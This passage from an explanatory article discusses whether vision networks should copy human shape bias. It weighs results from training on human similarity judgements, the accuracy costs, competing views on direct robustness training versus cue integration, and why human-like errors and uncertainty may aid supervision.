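The teacher assigns each pair a probability of belonging together. If the similarity is 2 between a dog and a cat, and 0 between each of them and a car, the probability for the dog and cat is $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + 1)$, or 79%. The student network learns to match all three probabilities.

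The training improved how networks handle broad distinctions, which ordinary networks did badly. The researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures in a triplet came from very different categories, ordinary networks agreed with people on 36% to 57% of triplets, where guessing gives 33%. After training, they agreed on 66% to 69%. A standard vision transformer had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background, and training moved the lizards closer to other animals.

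Robustness improved as well. Accuracy rose for every network on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points, and also rose on tests where the training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same class. With a single labelled example per class, the trained networks did better in 32 of 40 comparisons.

The shape claim rests on different tests from these. The main results include no cue-conflict score, common corruptions or adversarial attacks. The networks learned how people organise concepts, and people don't judge a lizard to be more like a dog than a leaf by outline alone. The robustness figures compare each network before and after training, so some of the gain may come from imitating a strong teacher rather than from the human answers built into that teacher. The results are good evidence that human knowledge can make a network more robust to unfamiliar photographs, but they aren't evidence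 that a human preference for shape does.

### The cost of the human score

Networks that gained a high shape bias have mostly lost some ordinary accuracy, as happened with both stylised and adversarial training. Lu and colleagues' method has the same trade-off, which they charted in a sweep before choosing their settings.

A supporter of human-like vision can fairly reply that ImageNet's test images favour texture, because they have the same fur and bark as the training images. A network that relies less on texture will therefore lose accuracy on them. In exchange, it gains some protection against distribution shift, but only where the shift damages texture more than shape, and many shifts don't.

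Raising shape bias also doesn't always reduce accuracy, since the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached a shape bias of 52% without a loss. The problem is pushing the score towards 95.9%, which is how often people choose shape over texture when forced to decide between the two, as with a cat's shape and a clock's texture. We can infer little from that score about how much weight people give texture when the two cues agree.

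For some tasks, the human shape-bias score on everyday objects is the wrong guide. Colour matters most in many medical images, and people who read biopsy slides don't go by outlines alone. In satellite images, texture matters most. BIFOLD's *Rethinking how models "see"*, a research summary from a Berlin institute, concludes that developers should tailor models to the features that matter in each application.

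### Three views of what to aim for

Lu and colleagues argue for copying human biases, because they think robust vision depends on how a model learns, not only on how much, and that human development shows how to train it. Kayyam, who also thinks that shape matters for robustness, holds a similar view. The best evidence for it is the breadth of the gains from the infancy schedule, which never targeted JPEG artefacts or rain. However, the contrast-only network from the same study is the best evidence against crediting those gains to shape bias.

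Others would train directly for the robustness they want, whichever cues the model ends up using. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training is the clearest example, and AugMix and noise training apply the same idea to corruptions. Oliveira and colleagues come close to this view, since they doubt that many designs need special training for shape. No method that only raises shape bias protects nearly as well as adversarial training against attacks at the usual perturbation budgets. Against corruptions, AugMix beat stylised training while leaving texture largely intact.

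The weakness of direct training is that somebody has to anticipate the disturbance. Adversarially trained networks, for example, classify foggy images poorly. People cope with distortions that nobody trained them on, and this is the part of human vision most worth having. A defender of direct training would answer that a wide enough mixture of augmentations covers most unforeseen distortions, and results on unseen corruptions partly support this.

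Doshi and colleagues argue that robust and human-like vision may lie in systems that "seamlessly integrate" local texture with the overall arrangement of parts, rather than favor one cue. Li and colleagues follow a similar idea by training with both shape and texture labels, as do Kim, Kim and Kim in their training on street scenes. Heinert and colleagues' results fit this view, since the classifiers that kept the most accuracy with either cue alone were also the most robust.

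Some existing models already encode both shape and texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures. The encoders kept both cues from a conflict image, but the language model tended to suppress one of them. By changing only the wording of the instructions, the researchers moved one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% without much effect on its accuracy. Shape bias is an odd training target for such a model because it depends partly on the user's instructions.

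A system that combines shape and texture still has to determine which to rely on when they disagree, and the right choice depends on what has happened to the image. It should rely less on an animal's fur in snow, and less on its outline behind frosted glass. None of these studies shows a network doing this reliably.

### Reasons other than robustness

Human-like vision might be desirable even if it added no robustness, because people could anticipate its mistakes more easily. A driver supervising an automated car with human-like vision can expect it to struggle with a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, as the driver would. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post because of the weave of a coat is much harder to supervise.

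Human-like uncertainty is useful in the same way, because a network that is unsure where people are unsure gives its users a warning they can interpret. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each network's uncertainty about a triplet with the time people took to answer, assuming that people are slower when they are unsure. For broad distinctions, the rank correlation was at most 0.18 before training on human judgements and about 0.5 afterwards.

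Closer resemblance to human vision isn't always better. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves note that human judgement is flawed and contradictory, and that perfect agreement with it may be undesirable in a technical system. The clearest case is a model that checks a person's work. Suppose a radiologist and a model each misread 5% of scans. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same scan 0.25% of the time. If the model misreads exactly the scans the radiologist does, both are wrong on 5% of scans, and the model catches none of the radiologist's mistakes.
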